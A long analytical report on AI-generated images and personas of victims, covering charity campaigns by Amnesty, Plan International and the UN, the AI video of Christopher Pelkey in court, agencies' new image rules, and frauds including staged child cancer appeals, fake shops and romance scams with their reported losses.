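Amnesty International did label its images as AI-generated, but it got into more trouble. In April 2023, two years after mass protests in Colombia, its Norwegian branch and other Amnesty accounts posted images of police violence against protesters. Such violence had really happened, and Colombia's human rights ombudsman had attributed at least 40 deaths to the police. One image showed officers in riot gear dragging away a young woman draped in the Colombian flag. Neither she nor the officers existed, and the stripes on the flag were in the wrong order.

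Amnesty defended the images at length in Vice's *Amnesty Uses Warped, AI-Generated Images to Portray Police Brutality in Colombia* (2023), saying that many protesters had covered their faces for fear of the security forces and that the authorities were prosecuting some who had not. Consultations with partner groups in Colombia had also led it to conclude that showing real faces would invite reprisals, according to Artnet News' *Amnesty International Faces Backlash From Photographers for Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Protestors*. Amnesty said it had chosen vivid colours and left imperfections in so that nobody would mistake the pictures for photographs. Each carried the words "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence" in small type in the bottom-left corner, according to Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images*.

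Critics disputed that the faces were necessary. Sam Gregory, a specialist in human rights video, agreed that anonymity mattered but said there were many other ways to provide it, according to Gizmodo. Photographers had taken thousands of pictures of the protests. Amnesty's posts also included an interview with Leidy Cadena Torres, a political scientist who lost an eye during the protests and later sought asylum in Norway. She had agreed to speak under her own name, but Amnesty published her interview alongside images of women who did not exist. Her story needed no illustration, and the invented women gave viewers a reason to wonder whether she was real.

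Amnesty took the images down, saying it did not want the argument to distract from the victims. It told Gizmodo that it had no policy for or against such images at the time.

In the same year, Plan International's Dutch branch released a film against child marriage. Its AI-made characters included a pregnant teenager, an older man and a girl with a black eye. Plan told the Guardian that it used AI to protect "the privacy and dignity of real girls". The girl with the black eye is an invented victim, or a stand-in if her story is based on a particular girl's. Girls do suffer such abuse, and filming a real one with a black eye would have been hard to justify. But Plan could have hired an actress, as film-makers did for decades, and audiences understand that actresses are playing a part. According to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos*, the film was still online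 in October 2025.

For another film, according to Creative Salon, Plan's British branch used model babies on a real set and animated their faces with AI, which spared an infant a demanding shoot. This seems harmless, because an infant can't agree to appear in an advert and viewers seldom think a baby in one is in trouble.

### The UN's witnesses

Unlike a picture that illustrates a claim, testimony is offered as evidence for it. In 2024 the UN put a video on YouTube that showed wartime sexual violence through "re-enactments" made with AI. It included AI-generated testimony in which a Burundian woman described how three men raped her and left her to die in 1993, during her country's civil war. The UN removed the video in 2025 after the Guardian asked about it. A peacekeeping spokesperson said it showed "improper use of AI" and risked blurring the line between real footage and "near-real" generated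 content.

The word "re-enactment" suggests that the scene was based on a real woman's account, but the spokesperson's statement did not make clear whether it was. If it was, the figure on screen is a stand-in, and the case for hiding the survivor's face is as strong as it could be. If it wasn't, the UN invented a rape victim to speak about a war that had many real ones. Viewers could not tell which, and people who deny atrocities would welcome the doubt. The UN could have had an actress read a survivor's statement and said so on screen.

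In 2025 a research centre at the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm, presented two avatars that visitors could question: Amina, a fictional woman who had fled Sudan for a camp in Chad, and Abdalla, a fictional fighter in Sudan's paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. Eduardo Albrecht, the academic behind the project, told the news site 404 Media that he and his students were experimenting with an idea, not proposing that the UN adopt it. A paper about the project nonetheless raised the possibility of using such avatars to make a quick case to donors. People who had tried the avatars objected that refugees can speak for themselves.

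Amina's makers presented her as fictional, so nobody was deceived about whether she was real. But that label does little to make her answers accurate. A visitor who asks her what the camp lacks will get a plausible answer from a language model that has never experienced a shortage. If the answer is wrong, no refugee is there to correct it, and an official who relied on it would not have consulted a real refugee.

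### Christopher Pelkey

The best-known speech by an AI victim was played in court on 1 May 2025, at the sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas. A jury had convicted him of manslaughter for shooting Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona, in November 2021. Pelkey's family showed an AI-generated video of him addressing the court. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words, and her husband and a friend made the video from old pictures and recordings. The figure in the video first explained that it was an AI recreation, then told Horcasitas that in another life the two men might have been friends, and that Pelkey believed in forgiveness.

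The judge, Todd Lang, praised the video and said he had heard the forgiveness in it. He then gave Horcasitas ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had asked for. Wales had asked for the maximum when she spoke for herself. Nobody can say how much the video affected the sentence, because the judge had also heard from the living relatives. Horcasitas's lawyer suggested that an appeal court might consider whether the judge had relied on it.

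Pelkey was a real person and the shooting happened. Only the speech was false, and everyone in the room knew who had written it, so by this report's definition nobody deceived the court. Relatives have long told judges what a dead man would have wanted, and Wales could have said the same words as herself. But a judge who hears a sister say "he would have forgiven you" can weigh how well she knew him, while the same sentence in his own voice sounds like a fact about him. Radford's theatre audience weeps for Mercutio without believing in him, but a judge who is moved in the same way still has to pass sentence.

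The table applies the four questions to each of these cases.

| Case | Does the person exist? | Did these events happen to them? | Are the words and plea theirs? | Does the help reach anyone like them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity Right's children | No | No | No | Yes, through school meals |
| Amnesty's protester | No | No, but to real protesters | No | Police reform would help others |
| Plan's child bride | No known girl | To other girls | No | A campaign against child marriage can help them |
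| UN's Burundian witness | Unclear | Unclear; many women suffered such attacks | No, a model generated them | The video was for awareness |
| UN University's Amina | No | No, but to real refugees | No | Nobody was asking for any |
| Christopher Pelkey | He did | Yes | No, his sister's | Not applicable; the plea was for forgiveness |

### The case for a generated face

The strongest argument for generated images is that they can protect people whom a photograph could harm. Jumbert pointed out in a March 2024 essay that software can now pick one face out of a crowd, so a picture of a family at a border or a student at a march may reach the people they fear. Survivors of rape or trafficking may relive what happened when a crew films them, and Girling and Adesina accept that generated images could spare some of them this. It is also hard for someone who has just lost a home to refuse an aid worker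 with a camera.

Australia kept journalists out of its detention camps on Manus and Nauru, and the detainees had no means of taking pictures. The law firm Maurice Blackburn had collected witness statements for a case that did not go ahead. In 2023 it worked with an advertising agency to turn the statements into AI images and exhibited them online. This is probably the best use of a synthetic victim on record, because the images had to follow what particular people said about particular conditions. Jumbert still wondered whether viewers who know that a picture is unreal will also doubt what it shows.

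The other argument is about money. Barollier (2026), who heads communications at the vaccine alliance Gavi, estimates in *Real stories deserve real images* that an image generator costs about $10 a month, while a photographer has to travel to the place. Arnold told the Guardian that American cuts to aid budgets had added to the pressure. Reda Sadki, who writes about learning in humanitarian work, argues that banning the tools would mostly hurt small local organisations that can't afford a communications team. Larger ones could stop using the software and bring the same attitudes to their photography.

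These arguments are good, but the privacy argument only justifies leaving out a real child's face, not putting another face there. A Drop in the Ocean, a Norwegian organisation that helps refugees in Greece, usually photographs them from behind or at a distance, which protects them well enough. For a Halloween appeal it used an AI close-up of a refugee girl, with a note saying that it did so to protect the real children. Its usual kind of photograph would already have protected them. The AI image added a face for donors to respond to, and the reason for wanting one was fundraising. That may be a respectable reason, but it has to be defended separately from privacy.

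Bracegirdle goes further, saying that replacing a real person with an AI image does not protect them at all. That is too strong, since a girl whose picture never appears is safer than one whose picture does. Her survey also found that staff who would not generate an image of a child were using AI to widen real photographs or change their backgrounds, and did not think of this as using AI. The people pictured had agreed to the original photograph, but probably not to having a company's software alter it or learn from it.

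### The case against

Image generators learn from existing pictures, and for decades most pictures of Africa showed misery. *The elephant in the room*, a 2024 paper on global health images, argues that stereotyped output is a predictable result rather than a glitch. Alenichev adds that the new images may end up in the training data of later models and make the bias worse. Hann (2025) argues in *AI Images and Ethics*, written for the Dutch aid organisation Mensen met een Missie, that these pictures can do this harm even though they show no real person. IBT's *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, an opinion piece from a British media charity, calls the practice exploitation of the communities the pictures represent.

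The stereotype argument applies even when nobody is deceived, because a clearly labelled AI picture of a starving child in cracked mud gives viewers the same impression of Africa as an unlabelled one. It also applies to real photographs, since photographers took pictures like this for a century. Kate Kardol, a communications consultant, makes this point in Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI*, where she blames the habits of the people who commission images more than the technology. But the technology does remove one check, because a real photographer may come back with something the office did not expect, such as a village that looks all right.

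A second objection is that photographs of suffering also serve as proof. When an army denies bombing a hospital, pictures from the scene may decide what people believe, so anything that makes real pictures easier to dismiss helps whoever did the bombing. Juancho Torres, a photojournalist in Bogotá, asked what credibility Amnesty could have once it published AI-generated images.

That doubt can harm people who never faked anything. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family in 2025 when users of the social network Bluesky decided that he was an AI creation, partly because the words on his blanket were garbled. In *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People in Gaza*, a Gizmodo article, Novak (2025) established that he was real, but the proof Ismail posted did not stop the accusations. A year later, an Australian investigation alleged that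 an influencer had raised money for hungry children in Gaza with pictures and videos that AI had made or altered, according to the Israeli news report *המשפיענית גייסה תרומות לילדי עזה הרעבים* (Walla, 2026). If the allegation is true, she gave people another reason to doubt real appeals like Ismail's, wherever her donations went.

It would be unfair to blame charities for most of this. Ismail's accusers were worried about scammers, and the few hundred synthetic images that researchers have traced to aid campaigns are a tiny part of what people see. But charities depend on public trust more than most publishers of pictures do, and one that saves money by misleading people with generated images can damage trust in the whole sector.

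Photographers can also lose work. The media scholar Roland Meyer said that Amnesty's images could devalue the work of those who had documented the abuses in Colombia, some of them at risk to themselves. Bond, the British network of development organisations, mentions the threat to local photographers and film-makers in *Artificial authenticity*, its summary of the East Anglia study. They live in the places charities say they want to help, so a charity's savings may come partly out of local incomes.

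Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (November 2026) reported on YouGov's *Bots for good?*, a survey of 2,097 people in the UK. Of these, 69% opposed charities using AI to create fictional stories or images of the types of people they help, and 12% found it acceptable. When the stories came from real people's experiences and a person checked them, 44% were opposed and 31% found it acceptable. People seem to object more to the invention than to the use of AI, though many object to both.

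CharityTracker research from February 2026 found more public acceptance, with 40% accepting charities' use of AI-generated images or videos and 31% not accepting it, according to Ethical Marketing News' *Charities risk losing public trust if AI helps decide who gets support*. When YouGov asked about AI-made videos, 16% accepted them and 58% were opposed. Small differences in wording or in the people surveyed could account for some of the gap, and what people tell pollsters is a poor guide to how they respond to an appeal. Experiments on disclosure test those responses more directly.

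Audience distrust is also a weaker moral argument against substitute images than it seems. Girling and Adesina found that donors often reject these images because they want an authentic witness, even if this compromises the privacy of the person in need. A charity that meets this demand may raise more money by exposing a survivor who would rather stay hidden. Donors are entitled to know whether an image shows a real person, but this doesn't give them a right to see the survivor's face.

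### The rules that followed

Several organisations wrote rules after these disputes. In 2025 Plan International adopted guidance that advises against using AI to depict individual children, which its own 2023 film would have gone against. The guidance is not a ban, and it may not cover AI images of crowds of children.

Health Action International, a Dutch-based group that campaigns on access to medicines, had a rule that its images should be positive and should not stereotype. In 2023 it made this rule part of a formal Image Use Policy, with a decision tree for staff choosing pictures. It added a section on AI after the comment by Alenichev and colleagues, but the central test is still that images of people should be "equitable, accurate, and serve to counter stereotypes". Most of the pictures in Alenichev's collection would fail that test, as would many photographs.

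Gavi has the firmest position, which Barollier set out in April 2026. It will never use AI images to depict real people, real communities or real-world settings. This also rules out a picture of an invented girl in a Malawian clinic, because the picture depicts a real community. Gavi still uses AI for abstract illustrations and animation that nobody could mistake for a record of events. Barollier, a former news photographer, acknowledged that some organisations can afford this approach more easily than others. Gavi has chosen to keep paying its nearly 100 freelancers to produce stories from the countries where it works.

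Researchers and consultants who stop short of a ban on AI images tend to recommend stylised pictures over photorealistic ones. Bond reports that audiences receive stylised pictures better. Girling and Adesina also want the communities shown to help write the prompts and approve the results. This would address part of the complaint about stereotypes, but would take up some of the time and money that AI was meant to save. Bracegirdle proposes a plain sentence saying that AI made the image, preferably with the reason and the prompt. Publishing the prompt would have shown Charity Right's donors how its staff had asked for a picture of a sad child.

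Nearly all these rules concern pictures. The *AI policy* (2026) of Liberty in North Korea, an American group that helps refugees, also covers what refugees say. The group does not use AI to generate refugees' stories or first-hand experiences, or to alter or paraphrase their words, and it labels any AI image that people could take for a photograph. A similar rule against generating stories would have stopped the UN's video at the script stage.

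## Fake charities, disaster images and romance scams

Rules like Liberty in North Korea's only constrain organisations that intend to follow them. The disputes over Charity Right and Amnesty were about whose face people were looking at and hardly concerned where the money went. Fraudsters use the same kinds of faces and keep most of the money they raise.

Some scammers show one victim to as many people as possible and take a little money from each, as a charity appeal does. Others spend weeks or months on one person and take as much money as that person can find. In 2025, 15,223 people gave an average of €35 to a campaign for a Ukrainian boy with cancer. An American woman, Jean Booth, lost $90,000 to an invented boyfriend she knew only through messages. A public appeal needs a face that strangers will believe for a minute or two, while a romance scam needs someone who keeps writing back,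 so AI helps with each in a different way.

### Sick children in staged films

In October 2023, reporters at the BBC World Service noticed a YouTube advert in which a girl from Ghana called Alexandra sobbed that she did not want to die. Her crowdfunding page appeared to have raised nearly $700,000. The reporters found similar films of sick children in several countries and traced the families using facial recognition software, social media and clues to where the crews had filmed.

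BBC News' *Children with cancer scammed out of millions fundraised for their treatment* (2025) describes how a man who introduced himself as Erez directed a 12-hour shoot in a hospital in the Philippines with Khalil, a seven-year-old who really did have cancer. The crew attached the boy to a fake drip, had his family pretend it was his birthday, gave him lines to recite in English and made his eyes water so that he would cry. His mother, Aljin, received $700 for the day. Months later, Erez told her that the video had not been successful. The campaign in Khalil's name had apparently collected $27,000 by November 2024 and was still open, although Khalil had died a year after the filming.

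The BBC identified 15 families who said they had received little or nothing. Nine of them, whose campaigns seemed to come from one network, said they had received none of the $4m apparently raised in their children's names. The totals come from the campaigns' own pages. Reporters gave small sums to two campaigns and saw the totals rise by the same amounts. This suggests that the counters record real gifts, but the totals could still be inflated.

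The families knew very little about the campaigns they had joined. Ana, a Colombian girl who recovered from a brain tumour, asked a go-between what had happened to her film, and the woman told her it had never been uploaded. The BBC found it online, in a campaign that appeared to have raised nearly $250,000. In Ukraine, the mother of five-year-old Viktoriia had signed a contract promising her $8,000 once the campaign reached its goal, but the goal was left blank. A Facebook post thanked donors in words she says she never wrote or spoke.

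The largest campaigns ran under the name Chance Letikva, an organisation registered in Israel and the United States. The BBC identified Erez Hadari, an Israeli living in Canada, as a key player. When Khalil's mother confronted him by phone, he said the company had lost money because of advertising costs. In reply to one of the BBC's voice notes, he said the organisation "has never been active", without saying which one he meant. He did not respond to the full list of allegations. Chance Letikva and four related organisations did not reply. The go-between in Colombia apologised to the families and said she had not known what was going on.

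A parallel investigation, the Kyiv Independent's *Sick Ukrainian children exploited in fraudulent charity campaigns linked to US, Israel*, obtained a fuller explanation from one of the groups. It identified 11 Ukrainian children in such appeals, all photographed at one clinic in Chernivtsi where none was a patient. Viktoriia's crew had filmed there too. The boy with 15,223 donors was presented as Daniel, a child with a rare brain cancer who needed treatment in San Diego. His real name is Daneil, he has leukaemia, and his mother said he was being treated in Chernivtsi and they had no plans to go anywhere else. The four families the reporters spoke to had each received less than $2,000.

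A representative of Hope for Life, one of the American nonprofits behind the campaigns, said it did "everything by the book". He said that 70% to 80% of the displayed total went on advertising, and that the organisation paid its own expenses out of the 18% to 20% left after commissions, then spent the rest on the family. The agreement parents signed promised them $6,000 to $10,000, or 1% to 2% of a typical total. The head of Tabletochki, Ukraine's leading foundation for children with cancer, said that 10% to 25% was an acceptable share for fundraising costs and that ratios like these were unjustifiable.

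If the representative was telling the truth, most of each gift paid for adverts to attract more donors. The operation would then be extraordinarily wasteful, but perhaps not theft in the ordinary sense. The appeals would still be deceptive, because donors thought they were sending a boy with brain cancer to California. He denied that anyone had altered diagnoses, but the Kyiv Independent found altered diagnoses in at least four cases. Most of the campaigns' Facebook pages were also blocked for users in Ukraine, so the organisers probably did not want the families to see them. The clinic's publicity manager, who had arranged the filming, said she had done it unpaid to help sick children. The clinic said it had known nothing about the fundraising, and dismissed her.

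In these staged appeals, the child and the illness were real. A former recruiter for Chance Letikva told the BBC that the network wanted "beautiful children with white skin" who were three to nine years old, spoke well and had no hair. An image generator can now produce a picture matching that description without a real patient. Khalil's film dates from December 2022, when no software could have produced a convincing video of a crying boy reciting a script.

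Using an AI-generated child would spare a family like Khalil's a dreadful day. It would also have made the fraud much harder to expose, because both newsrooms traced a real child's face to a parent, such as Khalil's mother in the Philippines, who could tell them what she had been paid.

### The borrowed baby

Adam Whittington, a former London police officer, founded Project Rescue Children (PRC) and says he has helped more than 700 children. In December 2022 he told his followers that his team had chased two men through a market in The Gambia, and that the men had dropped a basket with a newborn girl inside. He called her Mireya and posted a photograph of her in a gold blanket. PRC launched an online appeal and a sponsorship programme for her. Alex Betts, an influencer who was then PRC's UK director, hoped to adopt the girl. On a visit to The Gambia, Betts filmed herself playing with a baby,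 and more than 40 million people saw the footage.

Betts later fell out with PRC and searched the internet for "Gambia newborn baby". She found the child in the gold blanket on a maternity unit's social media page, in a post two years older than the rescue. BBC News' *Baby ‘saved from traffickers’ was borrowed by charity for photos* reports that journalists who went to The Gambia in May 2024 recognised the baby from Betts's videos, by then a toddler, in a village where she had lived with her mother all her life. PRC's Gambian director had taken the baby to meet Betts after telling the mother that some people wanted to sponsor the child. The mother had received a few groceries but no money, and could not afford medicine for the sores on her daughter's arms.

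Mireya was therefore an invented victim, made up from the newborn face of one real baby and the body of another. The former Gambian director admitted that the story was false. He said it was Whittington's idea, and that he went along with it because the girl was very poor and he hoped she would get help. His excuse is better than most fabricators' excuses because he had a particular needy child in mind. But donors gave money for a girl they believed PRC had rescued, and the girl in the village received groceries.

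In Kenya, PRC's website falsely described two sons and a granddaughter of a farmer called Joseph as orphaned, homeless or victims of trafficking or exploitation. One of the sons, Eugene, died soon after he was photographed in 2020. His picture stayed online until at least February 2024, and according to the website people continued to sponsor him. The "rescue centre" nearby was the home of an elderly woman who did not know that PRC was using her name. In Uganda, the television personality Sam Faiers raised £137,000 for another centre, of which £58,000 reached the local partner that was supposed to build it.

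PRC called the allegations "completely without merit, misleading and defamatory". It insists Mireya's rescue happened, invited the BBC to carry out a DNA test on the toddler, and says a member of staff used the other baby's photograph to protect Mireya's identity. It maintains that the houses in Kenya and The Gambia are rescue centres. It also says £58,000 was enough to finish the building in Uganda, and that it spent the rest on other children there and in the Philippines.

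The common advice that donors check whether a charity is registered would have worked in Britain, where the Charity Commission had rejected PRC's application in 2022. But PRC was registered in Australia, and the regulator there revoked its status only after the BBC got in touch.

### The orphanage opening

Australian reporters accused Lily Jay Hinson, an influencer with three million Instagram followers, of using AI pictures to raise money for Gaza. Her Lily Jay Foundation has also asked for donations for work in Africa. In one clip, since deleted, a blonde woman stands among smiling children and announces that a new orphanage has opened. ABC News Verify, part of Australia's public broadcaster, gathered evidence that the woman, the children and a banner in the clip were all synthetic, according to The New Daily's *Who is Lily Jay?*. A window changed position between shots, and some of the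 children's fingers were misshapen.

The foundation admitted part of this in July 2026. In Melanczuk's *Humanitarian foundation set up by Aussie influencer Lily Jay Hinson*, a spokesperson said that marketing staff had added AI-generated introductions featuring Hinson to "a very limited number" of videos. The spokesperson said these clips lasted a few seconds and were used "solely as opening hooks" before genuine footage of the foundation's work. The foundation has since taken down its donation page.

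This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the hook decides whether anyone watches the rest, and here it claimed that an orphanage had opened. If one had, someone could have filmed it with a phone. But generated clips do not prove that there was no aid. Charity Right used invented children in its adverts while running a real feeding programme for children, and donors could not tell from the foundation's videos whether it was also providing real aid.

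### Disaster pictures

After a disaster, people expect to see terrible pictures from places they cannot check, and they want to help immediately. In February 2023, after the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria, a Twitter account repeatedly posted an image of a firefighter holding a small child among collapsed buildings, with addresses for cryptocurrency donations. The firefighter had six fingers on one hand. A Greek fire officer had made the picture with Midjourney and had nothing to do with the appeal. Whoever ran the appeal only had to copy the file, so nothing in the officer's request to Midjourney would have revealed a scam.

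The best-known synthetic picture of Hurricane Helene, in 2024, shows a crying girl in a boat holding a puppy. The people who made it famous were not collecting money, and many were attacking the American government's response to the storm. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member from Georgia, left her post up after learning that the girl was not real. She said that people were living through worse and that the picture stood for their pain. Tom MacMaster said much the same about Amina Arraf, the Syrian blogger he invented.

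A more recent case also seems to have been about attention. On 26 August 2026, the day of severe flooding in Nepal, an account on X posted a video of water destroying a village street, with no particular victim shown. The post opened with crying emojis and a lament about nature going berserk rather than a request for money. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Claiming To Show Nepal Flooding Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a detection tool put the probability that AI had made the video at 97.2%.

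Other accounts post fake videos that don't involve a disaster. Lead Stories' *Don't Let Fake Father-Daughter Hospital Scenes Put Your Judgment In A Coma* (September 2026) described a series of videos in which a father weeps beside his unconscious daughter's hospital bed and asks for prayers. PolitiFact found at least 11 accounts that mainly posted AI-generated videos of American service members, some of them crying, with 29.6 million views between them. Some of the videos had labels, but commenters did not seem to realise that the soldiers were fake.

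A viewer who offers a prayer or a comment loses nothing directly, but the account holder can still profit. PolitiFact notes that such videos can lead people to websites that sell them things or steal their personal information. AAP FactCheck's *Girl's death exploited by AFL disinformation pages* traced a supposed fan page for Australian football to Vietnam. Its posts said that players had given money to a charity fund for the family of a girl who had allegedly been murdered, and sent readers to a website full of adverts, where each visit earned the operators a little money. The girl and her death were real, but the players had given nothing and the fund did not exist.

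Romance scams and fake charities are recognisable as frauds, but disaster images are harder to classify because one account can use an image as an illustration, another can use it as propaganda and a third can use it to ask for money.

### Struggling shopkeepers

In May 2026, the American broadcaster ABC News identified dozens of online shops that used AI pictures and videos to pose as craftsmen and small businesses in trouble. *Scores of online resellers are using AI to fool customers* (Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) describes a clothing shop that showed its storefront smashed and taped off by police, and a lamp boutique that announced it was closing after two decades. Reporters went to the boutique's address, on one of New York's most expensive streets, and found no trace of it.

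Denny Svehla, an Illinois musician who had been in business for 50 years, saw an advert for a cap maker who was retiring after 53. He bought a cap and added a tip. Tracking information showed that his order was coming from mainland China, and the cap's quality disappointed him. At least three sites, George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps, made a similar pitch. A representative of George's Caps did not say whether George exists, but defended the quality of the goods and argued that foreign-made products are not automatically inferior.

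That may be true of the caps, but Svehla also left a tip because he thought he was helping a man like himself. He would have had no reason to tip a warehouse, so the tip is good evidence that the claim about George was material by the FTC's test. Unlike donors to a fake charity, Svehla received something for his money, which probably makes such shops harder to stop. Most buyers will be mildly dissatisfied and may never learn that the old man was synthetic.

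Some sellers add a bully to their story. ABC News found four nearly identical videos in which different middle-aged men, apparently in the same garage, respond in the same words to an online commenter who mocks them for making lamps for children. In July 2026, Lead Stories (2026) examined two accounts promoting Christian clothing, whose supposed owners, "Lily" and "Taylor", were shown pressing designs onto garments that already had the word "Jesus" on them. Content from both accounts carried Google's hidden watermark for AI-generated material.

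Such advertising does well on social media, where people scroll quickly and buy on impulse. Reported losses to scams that reached people there were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). These losses include all kinds of scams, so they do not show how much of the rise came from appeals to sympathy.

### How a romance scam reaches the emergency

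A woman who gave $180 to Alexandra's cancer campaign told the BBC that she was then inundated with requests for more money, all written as if from Alexandra and her father. Her case began with a public appeal and moved to private messages, whereas a romance scam starts as a private conversation between the victim and one persona, with nobody else there to raise doubts.

AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes romance scams as beginning with unexpected contact, usually on a social network or dating site, from an attractive stranger whose photographs are stolen or made with AI. The stranger writes constantly, may declare love within a week, and claims a similar experience of any bereavement or illness the target has posted about. The stranger always has a reason not to meet, such as a job on an oil rig. That excuse can also make a later emergency more believable, because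 a man at sea could plausibly have an accident or lose access to his bank.

In some romance scams, the persona then becomes an invented victim who needs money for an emergency. A Frenchwoman lost €830,000 to fraudsters posing as the actor Brad Pitt, who said he needed money for kidney treatment and sent her AI-made pictures of himself in a hospital bed. Schelling's six-year-old has a whole country of possible donors, so anyone who ignores her can assume that others will pay, but the target of a romance scam believes that only she can help and that the man in the hospital bed loves her. To refuse, she must either abandon him or admit that the relationship was never real. Once she has made a small payment, refusing again is even harder, because it would mean that she had been wrong the first time.

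In the other common form of romance scam, the scammer poses as an adviser rather than someone in trouble, and the target pays out of trust and the hope of profit. PYMNTS's *FTC Sounds Alarm as Imposter Scams Steal $3.5 Billion* quotes the FTC's warning that one day "the conversation turns to money", and the scammer offers to help invest it. Official figures for romance scams combine the two forms, so they do not show how much people lost to invented emergencies.

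Targets do not always fully believe the scammer. *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’* (Linderman, 2026) describes Booth, 43, who in eight months never met her boyfriend "Donnie" or spoke to him by phone. On the day he was supposed to fly in to start their life together, she sat in a Thai restaurant checking her phone, and part of her knew that he would not come. Another newspaper ran the same article under the headline *She knew he wasn’t real. She was in love with him anyway*. Unlike Radford's theatregoers, who do not act on what they know to be fiction, Booth acted despite serious doubts, perhaps because she could stay in love only as long as she acted as though Donnie existed. Telling someone in her position that the man is fake may not be enough to stop the payments.

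### The people in the photographs

Romance scams also harm the people whose photos are stolen. For more than eight years, scammers have used pictures of Hunter Bigham, a furniture sales executive in Mississippi who lives with his husband and often posts about his life. Frontline's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, found 177 Facebook accounts with his face under variations of one invented name, Henry Clerk. At the worst point, up to 15 deceived people a day contacted him. Those who told him their losses had lost about $1.4 million in total, and some of them believed he was the thief and threatened him and his family. Platforms mostly rejected his requests to remove the profiles, and complaints to the FBI led nowhere.

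Neporent, Kofsky and Romero (2025) report in *'Why does this happen?'* that Scott Cole, a fitness trainer in California, has had the same trouble for 15 years. Other people are paid for the use of their faces. ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, found that intermediaries recruit models and influencers to make photographs and videos for dating site profiles. These profiles appear among genuine ones, often on several sites at once. One woman discovered that the man who had asked her to marry him had a wife. Because these sites charge customers for each interaction, they can make money from affection without an invented emergency.

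If the scammers had used a generated face, Bigham would have been spared most of this. But many targets eventually learn the truth by searching for the man in the picture and reaching Bigham, and a generated face would have removed that clue. The BBC likewise learned the truth about the cancer appeals through the families shown in them.

### The fake prince

Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the crown prince of Dubai, has more than 17 million followers on Instagram, and scammers have used his pictures and even his poems. *AI romance scam impersonating Dubai prince ensnares victims*, a report by the French news agency AFP published by eNCA, describes a Filipino domestic worker it calls Maria, who met the "prince" on a dating site and later saw him on live video calls. His lips matched his words, but the voice was not the prince's. She paid 100,000 pesos ($1,625), a year's savings, for a marriage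 certificate and a membership card that would supposedly help her find work in Dubai. When he asked for another 60,000 pesos for a hotel room where they could meet, she looked more closely at his Facebook page, saw that someone was running it from Nigeria, and refused.

A Romanian businesswoman known as Laura lost far more, over $2.5 million, to another man playing the same prince, according to allAfrica's *Nigerian Socialite Disguises As Dubai Prince to Defraud Romanian* (2026), which is based on an investigation by the reporting network OCCRP. The man allegedly approached her on LinkedIn and said he wanted to fund humanitarian projects in Romania, while an associate posed as his financial manager. OCCRP's *Alleged 'Fake Prince' Arrested in Nigeria* later reported an arrest and another apparent victim. At first the man presented himself as a benefactor of people in trouble rather than as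 someone in trouble himself, so Laura's concern for others was part of what drew her in.

### What people report losing

The largest official count comes from the United States. The FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of imposter scams of all kinds in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. Reported losses to romance scams rose 22% to $1.48 billion. (The agency's alert printed "million", evidently a slip, because the first nine months alone came to more than $1.16 billion.)

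The alert also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, which can only be a median. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives a median of $2,218 for the third quarter of 2025, when about 11,200 people reported losing a total of $398 million. The average loss was about $35,500, sixteen times the median, so most of the money came from people who lost far more than the typical victim.

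Recorded romance scam losses are smaller in Australia and Britain. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre recorded losses of A$28.6 million from 1,330 people in 2025, about A$21,500 each and 21.8% more than the year before. In Britain, losses were about £106 million in the year to March 2025, according to police figures.

All these totals leave out victims who never reported their losses. Many are too ashamed to report, the US Secret Service told ASIS International, a security industry association. An FTC official said reported losses were only a fraction of the true amount, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the real cost of online scams and crime at over seven times what people report to the FBI. Any such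 multiplier is a guess, because the data don't include unreported losses.

Donors to fake charities are probably missing from complaint data even more often. Few people would file a complaint over €35, and most of Daniel's 15,223 donors had no reason to think anything was wrong. People complain only after they discover the deception, so the most successful appeals are the least likely to appear in the data.

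### Whether AI changed the outcome

The FBI's report for 2025 was its first to include a section on AI. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). Those losses cover every kind of scam and are about 5% of the $17.7 billion that Americans lost to cyber-enabled fraud. The Consumer Federation estimates losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure, so it seems to assume that victims of AI scams report them at the same rate as victims of other fraud.

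People who file complaints know how much money they sent, but they seldom know whether a person or an AI wrote the messages they received. Those who suspect AI are likely to have seen something odd, such as a flickering face, so a count of complaints that mention AI tends to miss the convincing cases. It may also include people who blame AI for an ordinary stolen photograph. Even reporters who look into a case often cannot tell. AFP could not establish which tools had produced Maria's video calls. The AI Incident Database records a man who expected a relationship and a life on a farm, spent all his money on lodging and needed help from the municipality to get home. Nobody established who had run the profile or what had generated the images.

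Even a complaint that correctly mentions AI does not show that the scam would have failed without it. Maria had fallen for the prince's constant messages, and she might have paid without ever seeing him on video. Booth lost more than fifty times as much as Maria without a phone call. Charles Nwadavid defrauded six women in Massachusetts and elsewhere using only email and text, according to Fortune (2025). The national totals are also inconclusive. People reported losing $1.3 billion to romance scams in 2022, according to CityBeat, before most scammers had access to a capable chatbot. The later 22% rise implies that the total for 2024 was about $1.2 billion. Reported losses therefore fell slightly over two years in which language models spread widely, and then rose.

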